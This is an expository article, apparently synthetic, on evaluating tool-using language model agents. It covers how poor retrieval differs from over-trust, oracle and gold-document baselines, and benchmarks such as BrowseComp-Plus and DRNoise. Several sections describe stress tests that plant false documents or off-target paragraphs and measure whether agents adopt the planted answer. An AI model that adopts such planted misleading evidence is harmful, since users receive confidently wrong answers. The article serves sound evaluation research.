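# Separating retrieval quality from over-trust in evaluations of tool-using language model agents

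## What can make a tool-using agent answer wrongly?

A tool-using agent is a program in which a large language model answers a question with the help of outside software. The model writes a command, such as a search query, and the software carries it out and returns text. The model reads that text, then writes another command or gives its answer.

When a tool-using agent answers wrongly, the search may have returned poor evidence, or the model may have relied on evidence that it had reason to doubt. Over-trust means relying on a tool's output more than the agent's own knowledge and the other available evidence justify. Evaluators infer it from the agent's behaviour, by how far the final answer follows what the tool returned. A score that only counts right and wrong answers doesn't distinguish poor evidence from over-trust, so evaluators have to design the experiment to separate them.

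### The agent loop

Many of these experiments use a loop introduced in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a language model to alternate between thoughts (free text in which the model works out what to do), actions (commands to a tool) and observations (the text that the tool returns). The tool was a Wikipedia interface with three commands. "Search" returned the first five sentences of the page with a given name, or five similar names if no such page existed. "Lookup" returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given string, and "finish" ended the run with an answer. Each thought, action and observation is added to the context, the text that the model reads before its next step, so one observation can influence every later query.

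Yao and colleagues tested the loop on two benchmarks that later studies of misleading evidence have also used. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 112,779 questions about Wikipedia, most of which require combining two articles. The crowd workers who wrote the questions also marked the supporting sentences, and in one version of the test the model receives the two source paragraphs shuffled among eight distractor paragraphs. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences, often with alterations. Annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and recorded the sentences that justified each "supported" or "refuted" label.

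A HotpotQA question illustrates the loop. It asks which band a member of the rock band Mother Love Bone had belonged to earlier, identifying him as the musician who died shortly before its album "Apple" came out. An agent might first search for Mother Love Bone and read that its singer, Andrew Wood, died days before the album was due. It then searches for Wood, reads that he had earlier sung in the band Malfunkshun, and gives that name as its answer. If the first search had returned a page about some other band, the agent would have searched for the wrong person next.

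Later experiments vary this setup. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three commands and allows eight steps. *DRNoise* (2026) is a benchmark that adds one false document to an otherwise truthful collection. Its main agent has a single search command and up to 100 iterations. Each search returns five documents, and the agent sees a 512-token excerpt of each (a token is a word or part of one).

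### What the search returns

The retriever is the component that picks the documents. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a function that takes a question and a collection of texts and returns a much smaller set, such as 20 to 100 passages out of 21 million.

Keyword retrieval compares the words in a question with those in each passage. *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (2021) summarises the standard method, BM25, as relying on word overlap, how often a term occurs, how rare it is across the collection, and document length. BM25 needs no training. Dense retrieval uses learned approximations of meaning. One neural network turns the question into a list of numbers (a vector), another does the same for every passage, and the retriever returns the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product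 with the question's. Training moves the vectors of a question and its relevant passage closer together.

Which retriever finds the answer more often depends partly on how the questions were written. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?". The passage that answers it contains the phrase "the villain Sauron", so a keyword system has trouble finding it, while a dense system can match "bad guy" with "villain". On questions that people had typed into Google, their dense retriever put a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25, a keyword system. BM25 did better on SQuAD, a reading test whose annotators wrote each question while looking at the passage, with 68.8% against 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that the shared wording favoured BM25, as did the narrow range of articles behind the training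 data.

Comparing retrievers inside an agent requires a fixed document collection. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides one, pairing 830 hard web-research questions with 100,195 documents. Human annotators verified an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question and marked as gold those that contain the final answer, about 2.9 per question. Other benchmarks use "gold document" more loosely, for any document that annotators marked as containing or supporting the answer. *CORE* (2026) runs its agents on all 830 questions.

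### How evaluators score a run

Recall measures search quality as the share of relevant documents that the retriever returns. If a question has six evidence documents and the agent's searches return three of them, recall is 50%.

Exact match and token-level F1 measure the answer. Both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives 1 if the answer and the reference are then identical and 0 otherwise. F1 gives credit for overlap, and *BOS Summary* (2026) writes out the usual formulas:

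$$P = \frac{\text{shared tokens}}{\text{tokens in the answer}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared tokens}}{\text{tokens in the reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Two phrases from *SQuAD* (2016) show how exact match and $F_1$ differ. Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and the answer is "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. Without "the", the answer has four tokens and shares two with the reference, so $P = 2/4$, $R = 2/2$ and $F_1 = 0.67$. (Here $R$ is recall of words, not of documents.) Exact match can reject correct answers. When Yao and colleagues read a sample of HotpotQA runs by hand, 29% of the ReAct runs that exact match had scored as failures contained a right answer in different words.

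### Where a run can fail

A run can break down at five points between the question and the answer, and the repair differs from one to the next.

The search may miss the evidence. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, describe a system that failed to explain why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the reason referred to "the country" facing the Pacific without naming the Philippines, so the retriever rated it as barely relevant. Empty or useless search results made up 23% of the ReAct failures that Yao and colleagues classified. Such misses also depend on the agent, because it writes the queries. With the same BM25 retriever on BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 retrieved 61.7% of the evidence documents over a run and GPT-4.1 retrieved 16.4%. GPT-5 also searched more than twice as often.

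An agent can also answer wrongly because it never opens a document that the search returned. Chen and colleagues showed their agents only the first 512 tokens of each result, from documents that average more than 5,000 words. For 13.5% of the questions, no gold document contains the answer in its first 512 tokens. When GPT-4.1 was given a command for opening whole documents, it used the command 1.85 times per question, and its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, opened a document about once every four questions, and its accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point. Recall does not capture this failure because it counts a document as retrieved even when the agent saw only the beginning.

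An agent can also have the right text and reason from it incorrectly. One system in Leung and colleagues' collection, asked which of two companies had cut its liabilities more, added two figures that did not belong together and reported a reduction of $50 million instead of the correct $30 million. Reasoning errors were the largest class in Yao and colleagues' sample, at 47% of ReAct failures.

A false claim may outweigh the correct evidence. One DRNoise task is to name the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Combining vendor directories, certificate entries and shipment logs gives the answer, Brindle Components, which no single record states. The experimenters added a short trade review that explicitly names Orison Fabrication instead. This review is misleading evidence, meaning that it supports a wrong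 answer but contains no instructions aimed at the agent. An agent that answers "Orison Fabrication" may have had access to every record it needed. Leung and colleagues' list of sixteen error types does not cover this case because they excluded faults in the documents themselves.

Finally, the agent may never answer. Yao and colleagues saw runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, and they cut HotpotQA runs off at seven steps. When Zhang and colleagues replaced every observation with off-target paragraphs, GPT-4o took an average of 7.81 of its eight permitted steps, which they interpreted as floundering, and its F1 was 2.8. An agent that runs out of steps while still looking for something better can score as badly as one that believes whatever it reads, so a low score alone doesn't show that the agent believed the paragraphs.

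One of these failures can cause another, as when a poor first search leads to a poor second query. An agent can also answer correctly despite them. The best system that Thorne and colleagues built for FEVER labelled 50.9% of claims correctly, but only 31.9% when it also had to find the right evidence.

### Why a fall in accuracy does not measure trust

An evaluation can test for over-trust by planting a false answer among the documents and measuring how far accuracy falls, but the size of the fall depends on how accurate the agent was beforehand.

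Suppose two hypothetical agents answer the same 100 questions. In the clean condition, where the tool returns unaltered evidence, the agent with a good retriever solves 90 questions and the agent with a weak one solves 40. An experimenter then plants a false answer for every question, and each agent adopts it on 80% of the questions it would otherwise have solved.

| | Good retriever | Weak retriever |
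|---|---|---|
| Solved in the clean condition | 90 | 40 |
| Of these, lost to the planted answer | 72 | 32 |
| Still correct | 18 | 8 |
| Fall in accuracy | 72 points | 32 points |
| Share of solved questions lost | 80% | 80% |

Both agents follow the planted text at the same rate. The one with the weak retriever loses fewer points only because it had fewer right answers to lose, so judging by points lost makes it look more than twice as robust as the other.

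The table assumes that the planted document does nothing else. DRNoise gives the exact accounting for the general case. Let $C$ be the set of questions that the agent solves in the clean condition, $N$ the set that it solves after the false document arrives, $D$ the set that it answers with the planted value, and $n$ the number of questions. Then

$$\text{fall in accuracy} = \frac{|C \cap D| + |C \setminus (N \cup D)| - |N \setminus C|}{n}.$$

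The first term counts questions that the agent solves in the clean condition but gives the planted answer to when the false document is present. The second counts solved questions that it then gets wrong in some other way, and the third subtracts questions that it gets right only when the false document is present. Only the first term measures adoption of the falsehood, and it cannot exceed the number of questions solved in the clean condition.

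Measured results show the same distortion. One DRNoise comparison kept the same model, GPT-5.4, and changed only the retriever. With dense retrieval, the agent solved 81 of 100 tasks without the false documents and 12 with them. Of the 69 tasks it lost, 68 flipped to the planted answer and one went wrong in another way. With BM25, it solved 23 tasks without the false documents and none with them. Measured by points lost, the BM25 agent is much more robust (23 against 69), but it adopted the planted answer on every task it had originally solved, compared with 84% for the dense agent. These percentages do not prove that BM25 makes a model more likely to trust false documents, because they describe different sets of tasks, 81 for dense retrieval and 23 for BM25.

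A weak model, like a weak retriever, can make an agent look more robust than it is. On DRNoise, Qwen3-32B lost 7.3 points from a clean accuracy of 13.0%, while GPT-5.4 lost 66.0 points from 81.7% (averages over three runs). DRNoise rightly warns against reading the smaller loss as robustness, since Qwen3-32B gave the planted answer on 61% of the tasks it had solved in the clean condition.

Weak retrieval distorts estimates of a tool's benefit in the opposite direction, making them too low. Zhang and colleagues measured this benefit against a no-feedback fallback, a run with the same loop and prompt in which tool calls return no task evidence. On HotpotQA, the model Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.3 F1 in the fallback and 44.8 with a simple retriever that matched titles and words, so the tool seemed to add 22.5 points. They then used oracle retrieval, in which the experimenter guarantees that the search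 can return the gold pages. The clean score rose to 54.9 while the fallback barely changed, at 22.6. The tool therefore added 32.3 points, almost a third of which had been missed with the simple retriever.

The same experiment shows how retrieval can distort an estimate of trust. When off-target paragraphs replaced the evidence, the model scored 4.7 F1 in the first setup and 4.8 in the second, but the drop from the clean score grew from 40.1 points to 50.1. An evaluator who looked only at the drop would conclude that the model had become more vulnerable to bad evidence, even though only the quality of the good evidence had changed.

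Explaining a wrong answer therefore requires determining separately how good the evidence was and what the agent did with it.

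## What do oracle and gold-document baselines show?

An oracle baseline is a run in which the evaluator makes sure the agent gets the documents known to support the correct answer. If accuracy is much higher than in an ordinary run, the agent's own searches had not found enough good evidence. If accuracy barely changes, the agent probably had the evidence already and failed to use it. The strength of either inference depends on how the evidence reaches the agent, and researchers use the word "oracle" for at least four ways of delivering it.

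### Four ways to supply the evidence

The answer to the earlier question about Mother Love Bone is Malfunkshun. Finding it requires two Wikipedia articles, one on Mother Love Bone and one on its singer, Andrew Wood.

In the simplest oracle baseline, the evaluator pastes both articles into the prompt and asks the question. The model doesn't have to write queries, choose results or decide whether it has searched enough, so the baseline tests only how well it reads.

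The evaluator can also keep the agent loop and put only gold documents in the collection behind the search tool. The agent still reads the same instructions, writes its own queries and gets text back in the usual format. Zhang and colleagues ran their oracle retrieval behind the tool in this way.

An evaluator can also keep the ordinary collection and put a gold page at the top of the results. Wood's article would then appear above whatever the retriever found for the agent's query. The agent would still have to open the page, notice the relevant line and prefer it to the other results.

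The evaluator can instead put the decisive passage itself into the agent's context during the run, in this case the sentence that names Wood's earlier band. If the agent still answers wrongly, the error was not caused by missing that sentence.

| What the evaluator supplies | What the intervention bypasses | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gold text in the prompt, no tools | The whole search: queries, ranking, opening pages, deciding when to stop | Read and reason |
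| Gold-only collection behind the usual search tool | The retriever's choice between gold documents and the rest | Write queries, read, combine documents, stop |
| Gold page first in the results | Ranking | Open the page and weigh it against the other results |
| Decisive passage in the context | Finding and opening the page | Recognise that the passage matters and use it |

Limiting the collection to gold documents is the only baseline that leaves the agent's task otherwise unchanged. The instructions, commands and step limit are the same as in the ordinary run, and the tool still returns its best match for each query. Putting the gold text in the prompt improves the evidence but also removes the agent's need to search for it, so either change could explain a higher score.

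Pinning a page or inserting a passage spares the agent some of its planning. If Wood's article is the top result of the first search, the agent gets the name it was supposed to work out from the article on the band. With a gold-only collection and a command that returns one page at a time, it must still read about the band, find the singer's name and search for him. Bad queries do less harm in this setup, though, because every page in the collection is a gold page.

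### The oracle gap

The oracle gap is the difference between accuracy with the supplied evidence and accuracy with the agent's own searches:

$$G = A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{tool}}.$$

Let $O$ be the set of questions that the agent solves with the supplied evidence, $T$ the set that it solves by searching, and $n$ the number of questions. Then

$$G = \frac{|O \setminus T| - |T \setminus O|}{n}.$$

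The gap is therefore the share of questions that the agent solves only with the supplied evidence minus the share that it solves only by searching. The second case can happen when the supplied documents are too long for the model to read at once. The gap excludes the questions that the agent gets wrong even with the oracle, a share of $1 - A_{\text{oracle}}$.

### Better retrievers and perfect evidence on BrowseComp-Plus

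Chen and colleagues replaced the keyword retriever BM25 with a better, dense retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, on BrowseComp-Plus, keeping the agent's prompt and search command the same. In a separate oracle test, they put all the labelled evidence documents for a question into the prompt of two models.

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with the dense retriever | Accuracy with all evidence in the prompt |
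|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | – |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | – |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | – |

The better retriever helped every agent. Claude Opus 4 more than doubled its accuracy, and GPT-5 gained 14 points while searching slightly less often (21.7 times per question instead of 23.2). Because the task stayed the same, these gains are good evidence that the documents returned by BM25 had limited the agents' accuracy.

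GPT-4.1's oracle gap is 78.9 points with BM25 and 58.1 points with the dense retriever. The oracle score is the same in both cases, so the gap is a property of the model and retriever together, not of the model alone.

The retriever doesn't account for all 58 points either, because putting the evidence in the prompt also removes the need to search well. The two models differ greatly in how well they search. Qwen3-32B trailed GPT-4.1 by 10 points with the evidence in the prompt, and by 25 when both had to search with the dense retriever. Chen and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-32B's main weakness is reasoning while using the search tool. A better retriever can't help when the model doesn't search, and Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, although its instructions told it to use the tool.

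Their tests of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model deliberates, support the same reading. At low effort, the open model gpt-oss-20B made about two searches per question, retrieved 17.4% of the evidence documents and answered 13.4% of the questions correctly. At high effort, with the same retriever, it made about 24 searches per question, retrieved 49.3% of the documents and answered 34.6% of the questions correctly. An evaluator who attributed the whole oracle gap to the search engine would therefore include at least 21 points that the agent could recover through higher reasoning effort.

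The agent's queries also affect how much of the evidence it finds. When Chen and colleagues submitted each full question as a single query, the dense retriever placed only 14.5% of the evidence documents in its top five. With the same retriever, GPT-5 gathered 79.0% of them over a whole run. Another part of the gap comes from the 512-token excerpts. Giving GPT-4.1 a command to open whole documents, as the previous section described, closed about 8 points of its 58-point gap.

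The errors that remained with the oracle had different causes in the two models. Annotators reviewed the 6.5% of questions that GPT-4.1 still missed and confirmed that the documents were sufficient, so those errors came from the model's reasoning. Qwen3-32B failed 50 of the 830 questions because the documents did not fit into its context window. The oracle setup itself caused these failures, since an agent reading short excerpts would not run into this problem in the same way.

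The high oracle scores are also partly due to how Chen and colleagues selected the benchmark's questions. They kept the 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions for which they could collect documents and annotators could verify every clue. A complete set of evidence may not exist for a random web question.

### When the evidence is in another language

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, used the same benchmark to separate finding evidence from understanding it. They had GPT-5.4 translate the evidence documents and left the questions and answers in English. In the cross-lingual setting, all the documents for a question share one language, drawn from twelve that include English. In the multilingual setting, they are spread at random across the twelve. They compared agents using the dense retriever with the same agents given all the evidence directly.

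| Agent | Documents | Own searches | All evidence supplied | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Original English | 32.9% | 90.4% | 57.5 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Cross-lingual | 11.9% | 77.6% | 65.7 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Original English | 38.1% | 94.7% | 56.6 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Cross-lingual | 15.2% | 85.3% | 70.1 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Original English | 38.6% | 93.9% | 55.3 points |
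| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Cross-lingual | 18.0% | 89.2% | 71.2 points |

The gaps in the multilingual setting were similar, from 69 to 75 points. Every measured gap exceeds 55 points, so better evidence can raise accuracy substantially. But the size of the gap depends on the agent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger agent that Lu and colleagues ran only with search, answered 64.7% of the questions on the English documents, so its gap could be at most 35.3 points.

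Translation hurt the agents even when they had every document. GPT-OSS-120B lost 22.9 points with its own searches and 9.4 points with the oracle, so the gap between the two conditions grew by 13.5 points. The growth in the gap understates the loss from translation by 9.4 points, because that part of the loss occurs in both conditions and cancels out.

Single-language results show how misleading the cancellation can be. With Japanese documents, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered 4.3% of the questions by searching and 73.9% with the oracle. With Yoruba documents, the figures were 7.3% and 94.2%. The agent did worse in Japanese in both conditions, yet the gap between the two conditions was smaller in Japanese (70 points) than in Yoruba (87 points). These comparisons rest on 69 questions per language and a single run, so small differences between languages mean little.

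Lu and colleagues attribute the oracle loss to difficulty integrating evidence across languages. Some of the loss could come from translation errors. Expert annotators checked 200 documents in each of the eleven other languages and gave average ratings above 4 out of 5, but a document can read well and still mistranslate the one name or date needed to answer the question.

A further test confirms that the agent's queries contribute to the gap. When Lu and colleagues appended GPT-OSS-20B's current reasoning to each query, without retraining or replacing the retriever, the model's accuracy on the English documents rose from 32.9% to 36.1%.

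### Supplying pages, regions and facts in stages

A single oracle score shows that evidence helps, but not which step of reading it was hard. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore supplies evidence in stages. Its 1,124 questions cover 273 PDFs, which average 51 pages. The model receives the whole PDF and has to find the right pages without a search engine. Human annotators marked the pages that each question needs, the regions on those pages (such as a chart or a paragraph) and the facts that those regions establish, written as short statements.

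Feng and colleagues gave four models the gold pages, then added the gold regions, and then the gold facts. The pages raised the score of Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, by 11.6 points and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 4.1. The regions added little. The facts produced the largest gain in all four models. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 92.0%, compared with 70.5% without any help in the main evaluation, and the small model Ministral3-8B reached 78.6%, compared with 36.2%.

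These models had more trouble extracting facts correctly from a page than finding the page. A manual review of nearly 200 errors supports this. When a model had roughly the right location but extracted a wrong fact, it had usually misread a table, chart or text.

The size of the last gain calls for some caution because a written fact is a person's finished reading of the chart, about 20 tokens long. Supplying it removes much of the task that the question was meant to test. The stages are also cumulative, so a region that adds little after the page is known might have added a lot on its own by also showing the model which page to read.

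### Accuracy lost when every gold page was retrieved

If an agent does worse with retrieved pages than with gold pages, the natural explanation is that the retriever missed something. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, were able to check. They tested nine models on 1,452 questions about real PDFs, with human labels for the supporting pages. Each model answered from the question alone, from images of the gold pages, from the three pages that a visual retriever ranked highest, and from the entire document. Four of the nine show the range:

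| Model | Question only | Top three retrieved pages | Gold pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 74.9% | 81.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 72.5% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 59.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 51.7% | 70.5% |

Sourati and colleagues then set aside the chart questions, whose PDFs have only one page, and split the rest by whether the top three retrieved pages included every gold page. They did for 886 questions and did not for 153. GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models in the test scored 35 to 39 points lower than with gold pages when at least one gold page was missing, but only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower when none was. For these models, the oracle gap mostly reflects missing evidence.

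By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 even when every gold page was retrieved and the only addition was one or two other pages from the same document. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it.

Both conditions used the same prompt and image resolution, and the loss disappeared on the single-page charts, where both conditions supply the same page. The Gemini models used a different retriever from GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models, so the extra pages differed. The retriever is unlikely to be the explanation, because four other models shared the Gemini models' retriever and had overall gaps of only 2 to 8 points.

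For Gemini 2.5, most of the gap would therefore remain if a retriever always found the gold pages but still returned other pages with them. The lost accuracy also isn't evidence of over-trust, because the extra pages were genuine, with no planted falsehoods, and the typical error was misreading the right page.

Better evidence can raise accuracy above what a model achieves with gold pages alone. When Sourati and colleagues added human transcriptions of the tables to the gold pages, GPT-5.4's accuracy on table questions rose by 13.2 points. On tables from financial reports, it rose from 27.7% to 68.5%. As in DocScope, a model can have the right page and still be unable to read what it needs. A page-image oracle measures the value of finding the right pages, which can be much smaller than the value of having the evidence in a form the model can use.

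### Gold labels that miss some of the evidence

Everything so far assumes that the gold labels are right, but they can be incomplete because the same fact often appears in several places. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao et al., 2026) gives an example from MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long PDFs. One question asks for the highest share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The gold evidence is a chart on page 7 that shows 92%. The text beside the chart also gives the figure, and page 34 repeats it in another chart and in prose. If a retriever returns page 34 instead of page 7, the benchmark records a miss even though the retriever found the answer.

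The analysis applied to 154 test questions, and 19.5% of them had such a copy outside the gold evidence. Claude annotated the questions following a written protocol. Two human reviewers then checked a sample of 60 questions from two benchmarks and found some copies that Claude had missed. Correcting for this gives 30 to 33% for MMLongBench-Doc, though the correction is based on very few questions. Yuan and colleagues also found wrong gold pages for 12 of 220 questions, often because someone had confused printed page numbers with positions in the file.

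The usual scoring underestimated how often four retrievers put sufficient evidence first. The underestimate was 13 to 24 points on the 46 questions with a copy on another page, and 3 to 5 points across all 208 questions.

Incomplete labels have little effect on the oracle score, since the labelled page is enough to answer from, but they do affect the diagnosis of the ordinary run. If an agent reads the unlabelled page 34, sees the 92% and still answers wrongly, a log based on gold labels will record that it never received the evidence, and the evaluator will blame the retriever for an error of reading or judgement.

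Copies also weaken the reverse experiment, a retrieval ablation in which the evaluator removes the gold evidence to see whether the answer depends on it. Yuan and colleagues masked the gold region on questions whose input also contained a copy. Across four models, 76 to 94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When they masked every known copy as well, only 20 to 53% did. There were only 25 to 32 such questions per model, but the difference is large. An evaluator who removes one document and sees no change can't conclude that the model ignored the evidence and relied on memory.

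Larger collections make the labels less complete. When Chen and colleagues added a general web corpus to BrowseComp-Plus, the collection grew almost a hundredfold, to about 9.8 million documents. Standard scoring counts all the new documents as irrelevant because nobody had judged them. The dense retriever's measured recall in its top five fell from 14.5% to 11.6%, perhaps partly because it had found useful pages without labels. But the new documents probably didn't help much, since Qwen3-32B's accuracy with that retriever also fell, from 10.4% to 7.1%.

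### Documents that contain the answer without supporting it

Gold documents may also supply too little information. On BrowseComp-Plus, only about half of the evidence documents contain the final answer and so count as gold. Chen and colleagues describe a question about the number of publications by a certain author, whose answer is 7. The author's web page counts as gold because it lists the publications, but other documents are needed to establish that this is the author the question describes. An oracle made of gold documents alone would give the model the answer without the rest of the evidence for it, and a correct reply could be a good guess about which number on the page answers the question. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by including all the evidence documents in their oracle.

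Searching for the answer string is a poor substitute for human labels. The author's page need not contain the character "7". Yuan and colleagues found that the answer string appeared on none of the evidence pages for 46% of the questions in the MMLongBench-Doc sample. A string search will also accept pages where the right number appears for an unrelated reason.

Correct answers don't guarantee that a model used the evidence it was given. DocScope asks models to report the pages, regions and facts behind each answer. GPT-5.4, which was the best at locating regions, gave a complete evidence chain for only 29% of the questions it answered correctly. Its chains were partly reliable for 52% and completely unreliable for 19%. These figures mean that a high oracle score alone can't show that a model reasoned from the documents, but they don't show that GPT-5.4 guessed, because a model may use evidence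 that it fails to report.

### Answers that the model already knew

Models can answer some questions without documents. *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (Leto, Bhati and colleagues, 2024) compared closed-book answers with answers from gold documents. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, gives a model retrieved text along with the question.) On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral scored 46.7% closed-book and 84.6% with gold documents. More than half of its gold-document score could therefore come from what it already knew.

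The closed-book score provides a baseline for measuring how much retrieval helps. On these questions, gold documents raised Mistral's score by about 38 points, to 84.6%. Ten documents from ColBERTv2, a dense retriever, raised it by 17.5 points, to 64.2%, slightly less than half the gain from gold documents. Dividing 64.2% by 84.6% would give about three quarters, because that ratio includes what Mistral scores without documents.

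A model can score lower with weak retrieval than with no retrieval. With a single document from BGE-base, another dense retriever, Mistral scored 37.9%, almost nine points below its closed-book score. That document contained only 7% of the gold evidence on average. The prompt for cited answers instructed the model to use only the search results, so the score may have dropped partly because the model followed that instruction.

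Benchmark designers can reduce the problem by choosing questions that models can't answer unaided. Feng and colleagues used six leading models to remove questions answerable without the document. On VELD-QA, no model scored above 21.4% from the question alone, and on tables none scored above 4.2%. Evaluations still need a closed-book test alongside the oracle, because a question that was obscure when it was written may be in a later model's training data.

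### Can irrelevant documents beat gold documents?

The gold-document score serves as a ceiling in all these comparisons. In 2024 researchers disagreed about whether it is one.

Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, added random documents to retrieved ones. Accuracy usually rose, by up to 0.07 with four retrieved documents. They called this a 35% improvement, which implies a starting accuracy of about 0.20. The benefit remained when the random text came from Reddit instead of Wikipedia. One of the models, Falcon, improved when random documents were added to retrieved ones, but with gold documents it was only robust to the noise.

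Leto and colleagues tested a stronger claim they took from the same work, that adding random documents can raise accuracy above the gold-only level. They used 948 ambiguous factual questions from the ASQA dataset. For each question, they ranked the whole collection by similarity to it, divided the ranking into ten equal bins, and added five documents from one bin to the gold documents. Mistral's accuracy fell below the gold-only level for every bin.

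They also tried documents from much nearer the top of the ranking, since those should be the most distracting. Mistral scored 50.7% with gold documents alone, 49.9% with the neighbours ranked 5th to 10th added, and 49.2% with those ranked 95th to 100th. The confidence intervals overlap, so these small drops do not establish that the added documents did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either. The effect on citations was clearer, as the share of statements that Mistral's citations supported fell from 65.2% to 59.5% and 58.7% respectively.

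*The Powerless Noise* (2026) explains much of the disagreement. It reproduces the original improvement under the original conditions. With current prompts, models and decoding settings (the rules for turning a model's predictions into text), overall accuracy rises substantially and adding noise no longer helps. The paper attributes the 2024 effect to an interaction between the prompt, output limits and scoring method. The VELD-QA results fit this account, because all nine models did better with gold pages alone than with the three retrieved pages.

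The dispute shows that the gold-document score, which sets the ceiling for the oracle gap, is itself a measurement. A badly designed prompt can lower that score and make the gap look smaller than it is, or even reverse it. An evaluator should use the same prompt and scoring in both conditions and check that neither the prompt nor the scoring artificially lowers the results.

### What the oracle gap leaves open about trust

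An oracle run contains no planted falsehoods, so an agent that believes everything it reads could do very well. GPT-4.1's 93.5% on BrowseComp-Plus could equally reflect careful comparison of the documents or complete trust in documents that happened to be true.

An agent that retrieves poorly and an agent that trusts the wrong sources can show the same gap between ordinary and oracle scores. Imagine two agents that both score 35% by searching and 93% with the oracle. One usually fails because its searches return nothing useful. The other usually finds the evidence but believes a confidently stated error on another page. Better evidence would raise both scores by 58 points, though only the second agent has a problem with trust. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to plant false evidence and record whether the agent adopts it.

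## Does a better retriever remove the harm from misleading evidence?

Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out poor retrieval as the cause of the harm from bad evidence. They gave an agent a much better retriever and found that off-target paragraphs still lowered its score below what it achieved with no evidence. They concluded that the harm comes from the agent's dependence on misleading observations. The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion, because the off-target paragraphs replaced whatever the retriever returned, so a better retriever could not have reduced the harm.

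### One loop and five kinds of observation

The conditions differ only in the text that a tool call returns. In all of them, the agent has the same prompt, commands and step limit, and the model always picks the most probable next token and writes at most 400 tokens per step.

The main test uses 300 HotpotQA questions. Each question comes with two gold and eight distractor paragraphs, and Zhang and colleagues took their off-target evidence from these ten.

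| Condition | What a tool call returns |
|---|---|
| Clean | The normal search result |
| No Feedback | No task evidence |
| Shuffled | Off-target paragraphs from the question's packet, in place of the requested evidence |
| Plausible | The result of a search limited to the packet's distractor pages |
| Conflicting | A distractor page on the first search, then normal results |

Under Shuffled, a search for Mother Love Bone would return text about something else in the packet, and so would every later search. Under Conflicting, only the first search would go wrong, so the agent could repeat it and get the right article.

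The distractors are real Wikipedia text. A paragraph about another Seattle band contains no false claim about Andrew Wood, and it misleads the agent only if the agent mistakes that band for the one in the question. Zhang and colleagues planted no false answers in the packets, so they could not count how often the agent adopted one and could only measure how many correct answers it lost.

Under No Feedback, the model still reads the agent instructions and issues searches, so the condition differs slightly from a closed-book test. The difference in results was small for Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 60 of the 300 questions under No Feedback and 73 when asked directly without tools.

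### Value inversion

Value inversion occurs when an agent given misleading tool output scores below the no-feedback fallback, meaning it would have done better if the tool had returned nothing. A drop from the clean score alone shows only that bad evidence cancels some of the tool's benefit.

Zhang and colleagues found an inversion for every model they tested. In the table below, HotpotQA scores are F1 and FEVER scores are accuracy on 292 claims. The last two columns show differences between scores in the first three.

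| Task and model | Clean | No Feedback | Shuffled | Benefit of clean evidence | Harm below fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 30.7 | 11.1 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 22.5 | 17.6 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 36.2 | 2.8 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 13.1 | 49.9 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 17.1 | 56.1 |
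| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 25.7 | 39.4 |

The conditions rank in the same order in every row, and the order stayed the same under a different prompt. When the prompt required Qwen2.5-7B to write a short plan before searching, the model scored 47.8 with clean evidence, 16.5 in the fallback condition and 0.2 with corrupted evidence.

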